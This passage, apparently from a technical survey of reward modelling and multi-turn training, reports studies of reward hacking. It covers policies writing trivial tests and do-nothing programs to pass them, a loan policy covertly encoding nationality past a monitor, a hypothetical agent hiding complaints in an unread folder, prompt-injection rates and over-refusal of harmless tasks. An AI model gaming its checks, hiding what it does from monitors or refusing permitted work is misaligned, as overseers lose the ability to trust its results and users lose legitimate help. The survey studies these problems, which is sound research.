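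### Selecting among solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4, which had not gone through RLHF, and used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

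The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have missed an error in each of these, so labelling them was especially informative. In a smaller experiment, labels for solutions selected in a similar way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels for randomly selected ones.

For the main test, the generator (the model that writes the solutions) produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model selected one solution per problem, and 78.2% of those had the correct final answer. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score, instead of the product of its step scores, gave 77.6%. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model clearly beat both. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with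 100 solutions each, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues did not train the generator by reinforcement learning on these scores. The 78.2% is the success rate of a system that writes 1,860 solutions per problem and picks the one with the highest score. Selection can only choose among solutions the generator already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what it writes and may produce text that scores well for reasons other than correctness. The experiment therefore shows that step labels produce a better reward model, but not what a policy would learn if trained on that model's scores.

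The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also compared small ones trained on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size, probably because they show where a solution went wrong. There is a proof that, with good coverage, outcome labels need not require much more data, but it concerns what an ideal learner could do. Lightman and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in Uesato and colleagues' results to scale, since in their own data a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels.

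### What a step label means

A label can record that a step is correct, that it raises the chance of success, or that a person approves of it. These properties often coincide, but they can differ. For example, the digit-cancelling step is wrong but still leads to the right answer, and restating the question is correct but brings the solver no closer to the answer.

Whether a step is approved depends on what the rater notices. In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Before Bob's move, his bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved, but the generator counted only one way to return that colour, so it answered 1/6 instead of 1/3. The process reward model accepted the step, and a hurried person might have too.

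PRM800K mixes these meanings. Its instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step as one that also made progress towards the solution. When scoring solutions, the researchers counted neutral steps as positive, which removed progress from the score. Counting them as negative gave 77.4% instead of 78.2%, so the distinction hardly mattered for selecting finished solutions to these problems. It could matter more for a policy in training, which might learn to write many correct but useless steps.

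### Automatic labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, especially when judging the steps requires an expert. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts, which are repeated runs from the same point, as in the trip example. For each step, a second model completes the solution eight times, and a program checks the answers. A "hard" label counts the step as good if at least one attempt succeeds, while a "soft" label is the share of attempts that succeed.

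Such labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. In the example with the pupils, every rollout after the second step starts from 1/4 and will probably end at 25%, so the digit-cancelling gets a good label. The labels also depend on the model that completes the solution. If it recovers from a certain mistake in 10% of attempts, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 57% of the time, and the mistake gets a hard label of "good". If a problem is difficult and the model succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the correct step gets a label of "bad".

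*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. A step that raises the success rate from 30% to 50% gets a reward of 0.2, and one that leaves it at 90% gets none. The paper estimates these rates with a separate model, because a model that is too strong can succeed after almost any step, which makes good and bad steps look the same.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduces the compute needed for rollouts by using binary search to find the first error. OmegaPRM tests the middle of a failed solution, then repeats the search in the half that must contain the error, so a sixteen-step solution needs about four tests. This assumes that a solution stays wrong after its first error.

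Wang and colleagues trained policies on their step scores. Reinforcement learning with a reward after each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model, the same starting model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards therefore improved accuracy by about two points more than outcome rewards did, though accuracy here measures only final answers.

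### Testing the labels against human judgement

By 2025, researchers had better tests of whether process reward models find errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions in which experts with doctoral-level training had marked the first error. Even with reference solutions, the experts disagreed so often that the researchers discarded about 30% of the model-written ones.

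Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The models that wrote them are old, so today's rates may be quite different. The increase with difficulty matters more than the exact rates, because it suggests that a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is hard.

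*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of labels on ProcessBench. It used the F1 score, which averages a model's accuracy on flawed and on fully correct solutions and penalises weakness on either. A process reward model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5. One trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a language model scored 46.5, and one trained on the same 860,000 examples with rollout labels scored 40.1.

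When the models had to select the best of eight solutions, the order reversed. Models trained on rollout labels selected a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the language model's labels and 64.9% for human labels. A majority vote did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to grading only the final answer, which penalises a model for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step.

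This affects how to read the earlier results, since Lightman and colleagues also graded selections by final answers. A process reward model can do well on this measure even if its scores depend little on the reasoning process. Four of the open models that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

They also found that the last rollout score worked better for selecting solutions than the product or the minimum of the scores. The last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores can understate the chance of success. If that chance is 80% after each of five steps, the product is 33%, although the chance at the end is still 80%.

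To fix this, they kept only solutions in which the rollouts and a language model located the error in the same place. This removed about 60% of the examples but improved error detection. Their final small model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, but it missed nearly half of the errors in solutions with correct answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) again found that a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels located errors very poorly, and that the best performer had additional large-scale step supervision.

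### Why reasoning models moved to outcome rewards

DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial version, R1-Zero, whose reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. The developers used no learned outcome or step reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and retraining them would have required much more computing and complicated the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

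DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), citing DeepSeek's report, recounts that the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Other laboratories may have had different reasons for not using step rewards. The developers of Tülu 3, for example, also used checkable answers, but this doesn't show that they rejected step rewards for the same reasons.

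A step is hard to define even in mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) criticises the usual practice of splitting text at line breaks, which can divide a single piece of reasoning, especially in code. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the breaks because some solutions spread one thought over several paragraphs and others put several thoughts in one paragraph.

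R1-Zero's training compared 16 solutions to each problem. A solution's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 follow the format and four are correct, each correct solution gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This credit applies to the entire solution, so if the digit-cancelling solution is among the four, training reinforces the cancelling too.

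R1-Zero's reasoning also became harder to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, the developers added a reward for staying in one language, although this slightly lowered performance. They used learned preference rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness reward depended only on the summary given to the user, while the harmlessness reward also depended on the reasoning.

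*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards may explain why models sometimes guess a scientific answer and check it instead of deriving it. When only the final answer is rewarded, guessing is a better strategy than giving up. The paper proposes a controlled training experiment to test the conjecture.

### Reward hacking with step scores

A policy can also exploit step scores, and whether it does depends partly on how training combines them. Suppose a policy can either write twenty harmless remarks that score 0.2 each or solve the problem in five steps that score 0.6 each. The remarks total 4 and the solution totals 3, so a policy that maximises the sum will write the remarks. If training uses the lowest step score instead, the solution gets 0.6 and the remarks get 0.2, so the policy will solve the problem.

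*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a failure of this kind in actual training. With summed rewards, the model produced more and more thinking steps and fewer attempts at a solution. With another way of calculating credit that penalised solutions with more steps, it learned to write one enormous step. In some cases, it wrote only "Thank you" or nothing. The paper recommends using the minimum instead of the sum. Adding a reward for correct answers also helps, but a run that combined the two kinds of reward collapsed after 365 training steps when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores.

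*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several such hybrids. In one for programming, the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the code. This limits what a policy can gain from reasoning that merely looks good, but only as far as the tests cover the task.

Newer process reward models write out reasoning before they score a step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) finds that this helps on difficult problems, but that once the model has labelled one step incorrect, it is more likely to label later steps incorrect. Its scores for ten steps are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent checks.

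### Step scores for agents

Reinforcement learning for agents still usually uses outcome rewards, according to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which provides human labels for the steps of tool-using agents. *RSPO* (2026) notes that step rewards can speed up this training but can also conflict with the outcome reward.

Rollout labels are much harder to get for agents than for mathematics. Labelling every call in a 200-call run with eight rollouts each would take about 160,000 further calls. The agent would also have to return to the same state before each rollout, which is easy in algebra but hard once it has paid for a booking. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls rollout estimates unreliable for agents and infeasible on long, complex tasks. It instead derives a step score from already trained models.

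Some recent methods use step scores without rewarding the policy for them. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests process reward models used to guide an agent's search and end bad attempts early. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step feedback to choose which partial runs get more attempts during training, but the reward still depends only on the outcome. A misleading score then mostly wastes attempts, although the policy can't learn from a promising path that never gets any.

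### From good steps to a good sequence

If every step in a mathematical solution is valid and the last line answers the question, the answer is correct. But a series of acceptable steps may never reach an answer. In an early phase of Lightman and colleagues' data collection, labellers rated alternatives for each next step, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. It often got stuck in endless neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress.

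An agent's actions, however, can each look acceptable and still add up to a bad result. Suppose a coding agent has to make a set of software tests run faster. It removes a slow test that largely duplicates another, and a reviewer approves. It then removes thirty more tests, giving a plausible reason each time, until an important part of the program has no tests left. A reviewer who looks at each removal separately may never see one worth rejecting.

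Uesato and colleagues point out that judging actions separately also has a safety advantage. An assistant trained on total user satisfaction could earn more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If each action earns only its own rating, a later change in the user doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it. MONA, a later training method, builds on this idea. It removes an incentive to cause such changes, but an action can still cause them by accident.

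Uesato and colleagues' labels recorded whether all the steps so far were correct, which suggests a partial remedy for the gap. A reviewer of the coding agent could likewise judge the remaining set of tests after each removal. At the last removal, the reviewer is judging the whole run and has to know what the other thirty removals took out.

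## Training experiments with judgements of whole conversations and task runs

Suppose a customer asks a broadband company's assistant how to reset her router. The company has sold several models, each with its own procedure, and 40% of customers own the most common one. The assistant can give the instructions for that model or ask which model she has.

Raters who see only the next response choose between a full set of instructions and a question. If 70% of them choose the instructions and the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the instructions almost 5,000 times as often as the question.

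When raters read both conversations to the end, they prefer the one without the extra question for the 40% of customers whose instructions work at once. The other 60% follow the wrong procedure, so for them raters prefer the conversation with the question. Asking therefore wins the comparison of conversations by 60 to 40, although it loses the comparison of responses by 30 to 70.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, likewise argue that a rater can hardly tell whether asking a question was better than answering without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does next. They also give the example of a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake but raises the final price.

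*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) builds training data on this idea. Simulated users answer the model's question, and the preferred response is the one that leads to the answer they expected. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly. Conversations with customers who have the common router would count as ties.

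Comparing whole conversations still doesn't show how much better one is than the other. Suppose 55% of customers owned the common router. Giving instructions for that router without asking which one the customer has would win 55% of comparisons, even though it would save those customers only one short question and leave the other 45% with a router that doesn't work.

### Learning from finished conversations

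Lang and colleagues, mostly at Google, call their method multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). It uses a preference model, a network that takes two finished conversations with the same starting point and predicts the probability that a judge prefers the first.

MTPO does not score conversations, because preferences may be impossible to represent with scores. For example, if judges prefer lively lessons to thorough ones, thorough ones to short ones, and short ones to lively ones, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. MTPO instead aims for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If the three preferences between lessons are equally strong, that policy gives each kind of lesson a third of the time.

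Training works by self-play, meaning that the policy competes against itself:

1. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point.
2. The preference model compares the finished conversations.
3. From many such comparisons, training estimates the value Q(x, y) of giving response y after conversation x. This is the probability that the conversation, continued to its end, beats a fresh conversation by the same policy, minus a KL penalty.
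4. The policy shifts towards responses with higher values.

In the exact version of the algorithm, the last step is

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(αη) · π(y|x)^(1 − αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y))

where η sets the size of the update and α the weight of the penalty. Suppose the router assistant starts as the reference policy and asks in 20% of conversations. Against such a policy, a conversation with the question wins 58% of the time and one without it wins 48%. With α = 0.1 and η = 5, the first update raises the rate of asking to 29%. The opponent then asks more often too, but the gap in value stays at 10 points. The rate of asking eventually settles at 40%, or at 97% if α is 0.02.

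Lang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium. After t rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 32 · H · M² / (α²(t + 1)), where H is the horizon and M is the largest size the values can reach. Since M can grow with H, the bound can grow with the cube of the horizon. The proof assumes exact values for every possible state of the conversation, whereas the version for language models estimates them with a second network. Separate proofs address how many comparisons are needed to learn the preferences.

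The equilibrium depends on the KL penalty as well as judges' choices, so judges might still prefer a policy far from the reference to the equilibrium policy in more than half of comparisons.

### A teacher and a car dealer

In the main experiment, a teacher model explained a topic such as photosynthesis to a student model. The student might prefer hands-on activities and become anxious or rude without them, and the teacher had to find this out. Small T5 models played both roles after training on example dialogues written by Gemini Ultra, a large Google model.

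Gemini also judged the conversations. Its instructions were to look for clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation, and to consider more than whether the student understood the topic. A high win rate therefore means that Gemini judged the lesson better by these criteria, but doesn't show that anyone would learn more from it.

Lang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of single-turn training. In one, Gemini read the conversation so far and predicted which of two next responses would lead to a better interaction. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation from both responses and compared the results, much like the method used to produce rollout labels in mathematics.

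Among 3-billion-parameter models, the best version of MTPO beat the supervised starting model in 96% of comparisons and RLHF trained on Gemini's single-turn predictions in at least 93%. It also beat multi-turn RLHF, which learns an ordinary reward for whole conversations, in 86%. Multi-turn RLHF beat the single-turn version in 82% of comparisons at this size but only 55% with 770-million-parameter models, so the benefit of whole-conversation feedback depended heavily on the model and the algorithm.

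A weaker judge, Flan-T5 XL, compared more of the methods. In its comparisons, MTPO won only 63% of the time against RLHF trained on labels from continued conversations. Those labels also took the ending into account, but Lang and colleagues suggest that they went out of date as the policy changed.

These results also show why a single score per policy can mislead. Single-turn RLHF beat the starting model 84% of the time, and multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF 60% of the time. If each policy had one Bradley-Terry score, multi-turn RLHF would have beaten the starting model about 88% of the time, but it won 79% of the time.

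In the second experiment, a simulated dealer tried to sell a car for as much as possible. Training directly on the sale price gave an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 from comparisons alone. When the methods learned from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF 53.2. Comparisons can thus replace a known reward with little loss of performance. But the reward was based on the dealer's sale price, so a customer overpaying counted as a success.

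### Earlier turns written by another model

Developers often train on existing dialogues by treating everything before the last response as fixed context, so the earlier turns come from another model. This creates a mismatch between training and use, called covariate shift, because in use the policy has to continue from its own earlier turns, including mistakes it never saw in training.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, remove it with a method called REFUEL. The current policy talks to a simulated user. Training then goes back to a random turn, has the policy write a second response there, and plays that conversation to its end as well. A reward model scores the two finished conversations as r and r′, and the policy learns to satisfy

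(1/η) · [log(π_new(y|s) / π(y|s)) − log(π_new(y′|s) / π(y′|s))] = r − r′

Here s is the conversation up to that turn, and y and y′ are the two responses. As in DPO, the policy's own probabilities stand in for a reward, but this reward comes at the end of the conversation.

REFUEL also doesn't need a critic, the extra network that MTPO uses to estimate how a conversation will turn out. It uses the difference between two actual endings instead, which saves a lot of memory when the critic would be as large as the policy. A single pair gives a noisy estimate because the user might have replied differently, but the errors average out over many pairs.

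In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to a 70-billion-parameter one that played the user, for up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the trained models' conversations with those of the starting model. Four of the methods share essentially the same update rule, so they show what each change contributes:

| Earlier turns come from | Turn trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average over five turns |
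|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dialogues | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Existing dialogues | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Own conversations | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Own conversations | Any (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change alone adds almost 3 points to the average, and together they add 5. The method in the first row produced the best first responses but the worst fifth responses, so anyone testing only first responses would have chosen the wrong method.

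Gao and colleagues also report that REFUEL's small model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama in longer conversations. At turn 5, the small model's win rate was 58.6% and the larger model's was 55.4%, but each rate comes from 500 test conversations, so the difference could be due to chance. The larger model was well ahead in the first two turns and had the higher average win rate.

In a second test, the user's questions came from existing datasets. On Anthropic's dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons, against 80.2% for the next best method. Because the questions were fixed in advance, a clarifying question would never get an answer, so the test couldn't show any benefit from asking one.

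REFUEL comes with a proof that it can match any policy whose conversations its training covers, provided it predicts differences in reward well. But if a policy never asks a clarifying question during training, the training provides no data on what asking would achieve.

### Runs of different lengths

In DPO, the constant Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Two runs of an agent lead to different states after the first action, and each state has its own Z, so the constants don't cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, solve this problem by changing the KL penalty. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy reaches each state-action pair, rather than changes in its action probabilities at each state, so all pairs share one Z.

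The term log Z still appears once per step, so a ten-step run contributes 10 · log Z and a four-step run contributes 4 · log Z. Subtracting one from the other leaves 6 · log Z. DMPO averages over the steps of each run instead of adding them up, so each run contributes one log Z and the two cancel.

The resulting loss gives early actions more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps, the first action counts about 17 times as much as the last. This weighting helps when failed runs end in meaningless repetition, but it could be a drawback when the last action is an irreversible payment. Shi and colleagues describe the loss as a good approximation and say that, in general, no loss can exactly optimise the intended goal in such environments.

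DMPO was tested with 7-billion-parameter models on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. Expert runs were treated as preferred and the model's own runs as rejected, so nobody had to compare them. With low-quality runs filtered out, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar types of science task, compared with 0.685 for an earlier method based on ordinary DPO. On shopping, DMPO scored 0.701 and the earlier method 0.698. With a Llama model and the low-quality runs included, ordinary DPO scored 0.474 on familiar household tasks, compared with 0.433 for DMPO.

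The uncancelled Z therefore did limited harm on these tasks. It may matter more on longer tasks, since ordinary DPO got worse quickly as the rejected runs grew longer, while DMPO held steady. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes other variants that compare key segments of a conversation or groups of related actions, which makes it easier to tell what went wrong in a long task run.

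### Agents that can refuse

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) apply whole-run comparisons to the safety of tool-using agents. In their framework, MOSAIC, the agent first writes a plan and can then write a safety check before it calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses. Refusal is a tool call that states a reason and ends the run, so training can reward it like any other action.

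The training tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks, some harmful and some harmless. The agent ran each task four times, and GPT-4o compared every pair of runs. A run earned 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, so it could earn up to 3 points. The reward also included a smaller bonus for correct formatting and a smaller penalty for long outputs.

Comparisons of whole runs can reflect when something went wrong. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. One agent refuses at once, and another opens the login page and enters the password before stopping. Neither sends the password to the stranger, so a check of the outcome might rate them equally, but a judge who reads both runs can prefer the first.

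Agarwal and colleagues trained three open models and tested them on other benchmarks. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. Agent Security Bench tests prompt injection, in which an attacker's instruction appears in the user's prompt (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect). The table below shows results before and after training, with AgentHarm in the first three rows and Agent Security Bench in the rest.

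| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Direct injections followed | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Indirect injections followed | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
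| Harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

Qwen2.5 became safer but completed somewhat fewer harmless tasks. Qwen3 completed almost twice as many harmless tasks as before, mostly because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning, but it also refused more of them. Phi-4 became more useful and less safe. After training, all three models refused 87% to 89% of harmful tasks and 15% to 23% of harmless ones. This suggests that training moved each model towards the judge's balance between caution and helpfulness.

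That balance wasn't always sensible. GPT-4o was instructed that an agent should not refuse harmless tasks. Yet in one published example, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy, and the run that refused scored 2 points, while two runs that answered from general knowledge scored 1 and 0.5. Only a run that found and read a relevant file scored higher, with 2.5.

PrivacyLens tests whether agents reveal private information. After training, Qwen2.5 leaked it in 26% of runs, down from 32%, and became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but its helpfulness score dropped from 0.87 to 0.76.

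To test the value of comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with a judge that rated one run at a time. That version refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the version trained on comparisons, and followed 51% of direct injections, compared with 42%. It also refused fewer harmless tasks (10% compared with 15%) and completed more of them (89% compared with 84%). The single-run judge could only answer "appropriate" or "inappropriate", so four acceptable runs would all get the same rating even if one was clearly better. A finer scale might have closed part of the gap.

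The evidence for the explicit safety check is mixed too. Without the check, Qwen2.5 refused only 59% of harmful tasks, but followed fewer indirect injections (24% instead of 33%) and completed more harmless tasks (94%). The trained Qwen3 wrote a safety check in 0.1% of its turns, so the checks can't explain its improvement.

### The cost of judging long material

To produce one label, a rater reads two new responses when working turn by turn, but twenty when comparing two ten-turn conversations. Comparing agent runs takes even more work. MOSAIC needs six comparisons per task, or about 12,000 for one pass through 2,000 tasks. At ten minutes each, these would take people 2,000 hours, and the next pass would need new comparisons because the agent has changed and produces new runs.

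None of these four training experiments had people compare whole conversations or task runs. Lang and colleagues used Gemini's preferences, although their title includes "human feedback", and say that matching those preferences was their actual goal. Human preferences could enter REFUEL's training only through the data used to train its ready-made reward model, and GPT-4 did the final judging. DMPO relied on expert runs and the simulators' scores. MOSAIC used GPT-4o for training and automated graders, including GPT-4o, for testing. The closest evidence from human raters still comes from the 2017 work with short clips and Anthropic's turn-by-turn comparisons.

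AI judges make such training affordable, but they have biases. In one MOSAIC training run, GPT-4o preferred the task run it was shown first about 60% of the time. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring any particular behaviour, but the bias still adds noise. GPT-4o also read the agent's plans and safety checks, so the agent could in principle be rewarded for sounding careful.

Simulated users can also mislead training, particularly about clarifying questions. The router example assumed that every customer answers the assistant's question. If a third of them closed the chat instead, asking the question and giving the instructions would each win 40% of comparisons, and neither would fix the router in the remaining 20%. A developer whose simulated customers always reply would not see that asking had lost its advantage.

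## Training experiments in which optimising over several steps goes wrong

Training on whole conversations or task runs reinforces any early action that raises the final score. The broadband company's assistant learned to ask a useful question this way, but another agent could learn to make the final score less accurate.

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices and earns a point for each invoice it closes without a complaint. It sets up an email filter that moves complaints to a folder nobody reads, then closes every invoice without checking it. The filter earns nothing by itself, and without it complaints would keep some of the unchecked invoices from earning points, but with both steps the agent earns a point for every invoice. A reviewer who sees only the filter might mistake it for routine inbox organisation.

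Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* as following an undesired strategy over several steps to earn a high total reward, where at least two of the steps are each necessary for that reward but insufficient alone. Sycophancy is usually a single-step hack, because one flattering response can earn a high rating on its own. Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails when the overseer can't tell that anything is wrong.

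### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the reward for that step plus all later rewards. MONA trains it on

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model. Later rewards don't count.

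In the invoice example, suppose the agent closes 20 invoices without a complaint if it sets up the filter, and 15 if it checks them properly. Ordinary RL therefore favours the filter. Under MONA, setting up the filter earns only what the overseer expects it to contribute. An overseer who sees no use for the filter gives it 0, even without recognising it as a trick, and the policy learns to start checking invoices instead. But an overseer who thinks the filter will keep the inbox tidy may reward it, and then MONA reinforces it too.

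RLHF on single responses already has much the same structure as MONA. MONA keeps that structure when agents act over many steps, and lets developers add rewards from the environment.

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about incentives. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its training. With ordinary RL, the action a_i affects the resulting state s_i, which affects s_(i+1), and so on to the end. The rewards at all these states count, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from s_i onwards. With MONA, only r_I and r_A at step i count, so the agent has a control incentive on s_i and these two rewards, and on nothing later.

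This leaves an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by giving the overseer a misleading reason for the filter. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a policy can do things that training doesn't reward. It may have learned to do them earlier, or an action that looks good for other reasons may happen to set up a later hack.

Farquhar and colleagues explain that they can't easily prove more than this, because a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. A policy that looks one step ahead picks the first path and gets 91 in total. A policy that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and gets −91. A policy that looks three steps ahead picks the first path again. A short-sighted policy can therefore happen to find a strategy that brings high reward much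 later, whether that strategy is good or bad, although they think it unlikely to find complex hacks this way.

### Easy tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments they designed to encourage multi-step reward hacking. They gave both methods the same rewards for each step and varied only how far ahead training counted rewards, so better supervision can't explain the results.

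In one environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already good at such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn.

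The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose thorough and easy tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total is 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 with thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 with easy ones, so ordinary RL favours easy tests. MONA leaves the program score out of the reward for writing tests, so both kinds get 0.09.

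The researchers ran each method ten times. Policies trained with ordinary RL earned more reward, but their programs did worse on high-quality held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, one such policy answered a sorting problem with ten copies of the same test, which used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA policy used Python's built-in sorting function. The reward included a penalty of 0.002 points per character, so leaving out the sorting, which saves eight characters, raised the reward by 0.016 points. The tests no longer distinguished the two programs, so even this small gain favoured the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues think the length penalty made the behaviour particularly strong.

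MONA removed the incentive to make the tests easy, but it did not reward thorough tests, because the test score did not measure coverage. The breadth of the tests therefore depended on what the starting model already tended to write. If easy tests had scored slightly higher for correctness, perhaps because they are easier to get right, MONA would have reinforced them too.

Ordinary RL doesn't always find such hacks. In early versions of this environment, the model rarely tried them, and both methods produced honest policies. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction for two bidding agents, expecting ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training setup and call the result inconclusive.

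### Loan decisions

In the second environment, Gemini had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only its rewritten text. A monitor, again a language model, lowered the reward for the rewriting step if the text mentioned or hinted at nationality. The decision earned +1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't.

The researchers constructed the data so that discriminating by nationality would increase the reward. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the label 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A policy that ignores nationality can therefore get an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a policy that uses it can get 1.

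Over five runs of each method, MONA reached about 0.4 and ordinary RL went well above that. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 for both methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy trained with ordinary RL had learned to convey nationality through subtle differences in how it described otherwise identical applicants.

To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary policy's reward fell sharply, so nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA policy's reward hardly changed.

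In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded the policy for mentioning nationality. The policy still used nationality without mentioning it openly, which suggests that the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training, probably because of earlier safety training, and that this made it easier to learn to use nationality covertly. Removing a monitor from the reward may therefore not be enough to keep a policy's reasoning visible.

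The researchers also checked whether this was a multi-step hack by giving the policy's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions received almost as much reward as the policy's own, so the hack needed little coordination between steps. Later, the policy did considerably better than the copy because it had learned to use the hints in its own summaries.

### A blocked camera

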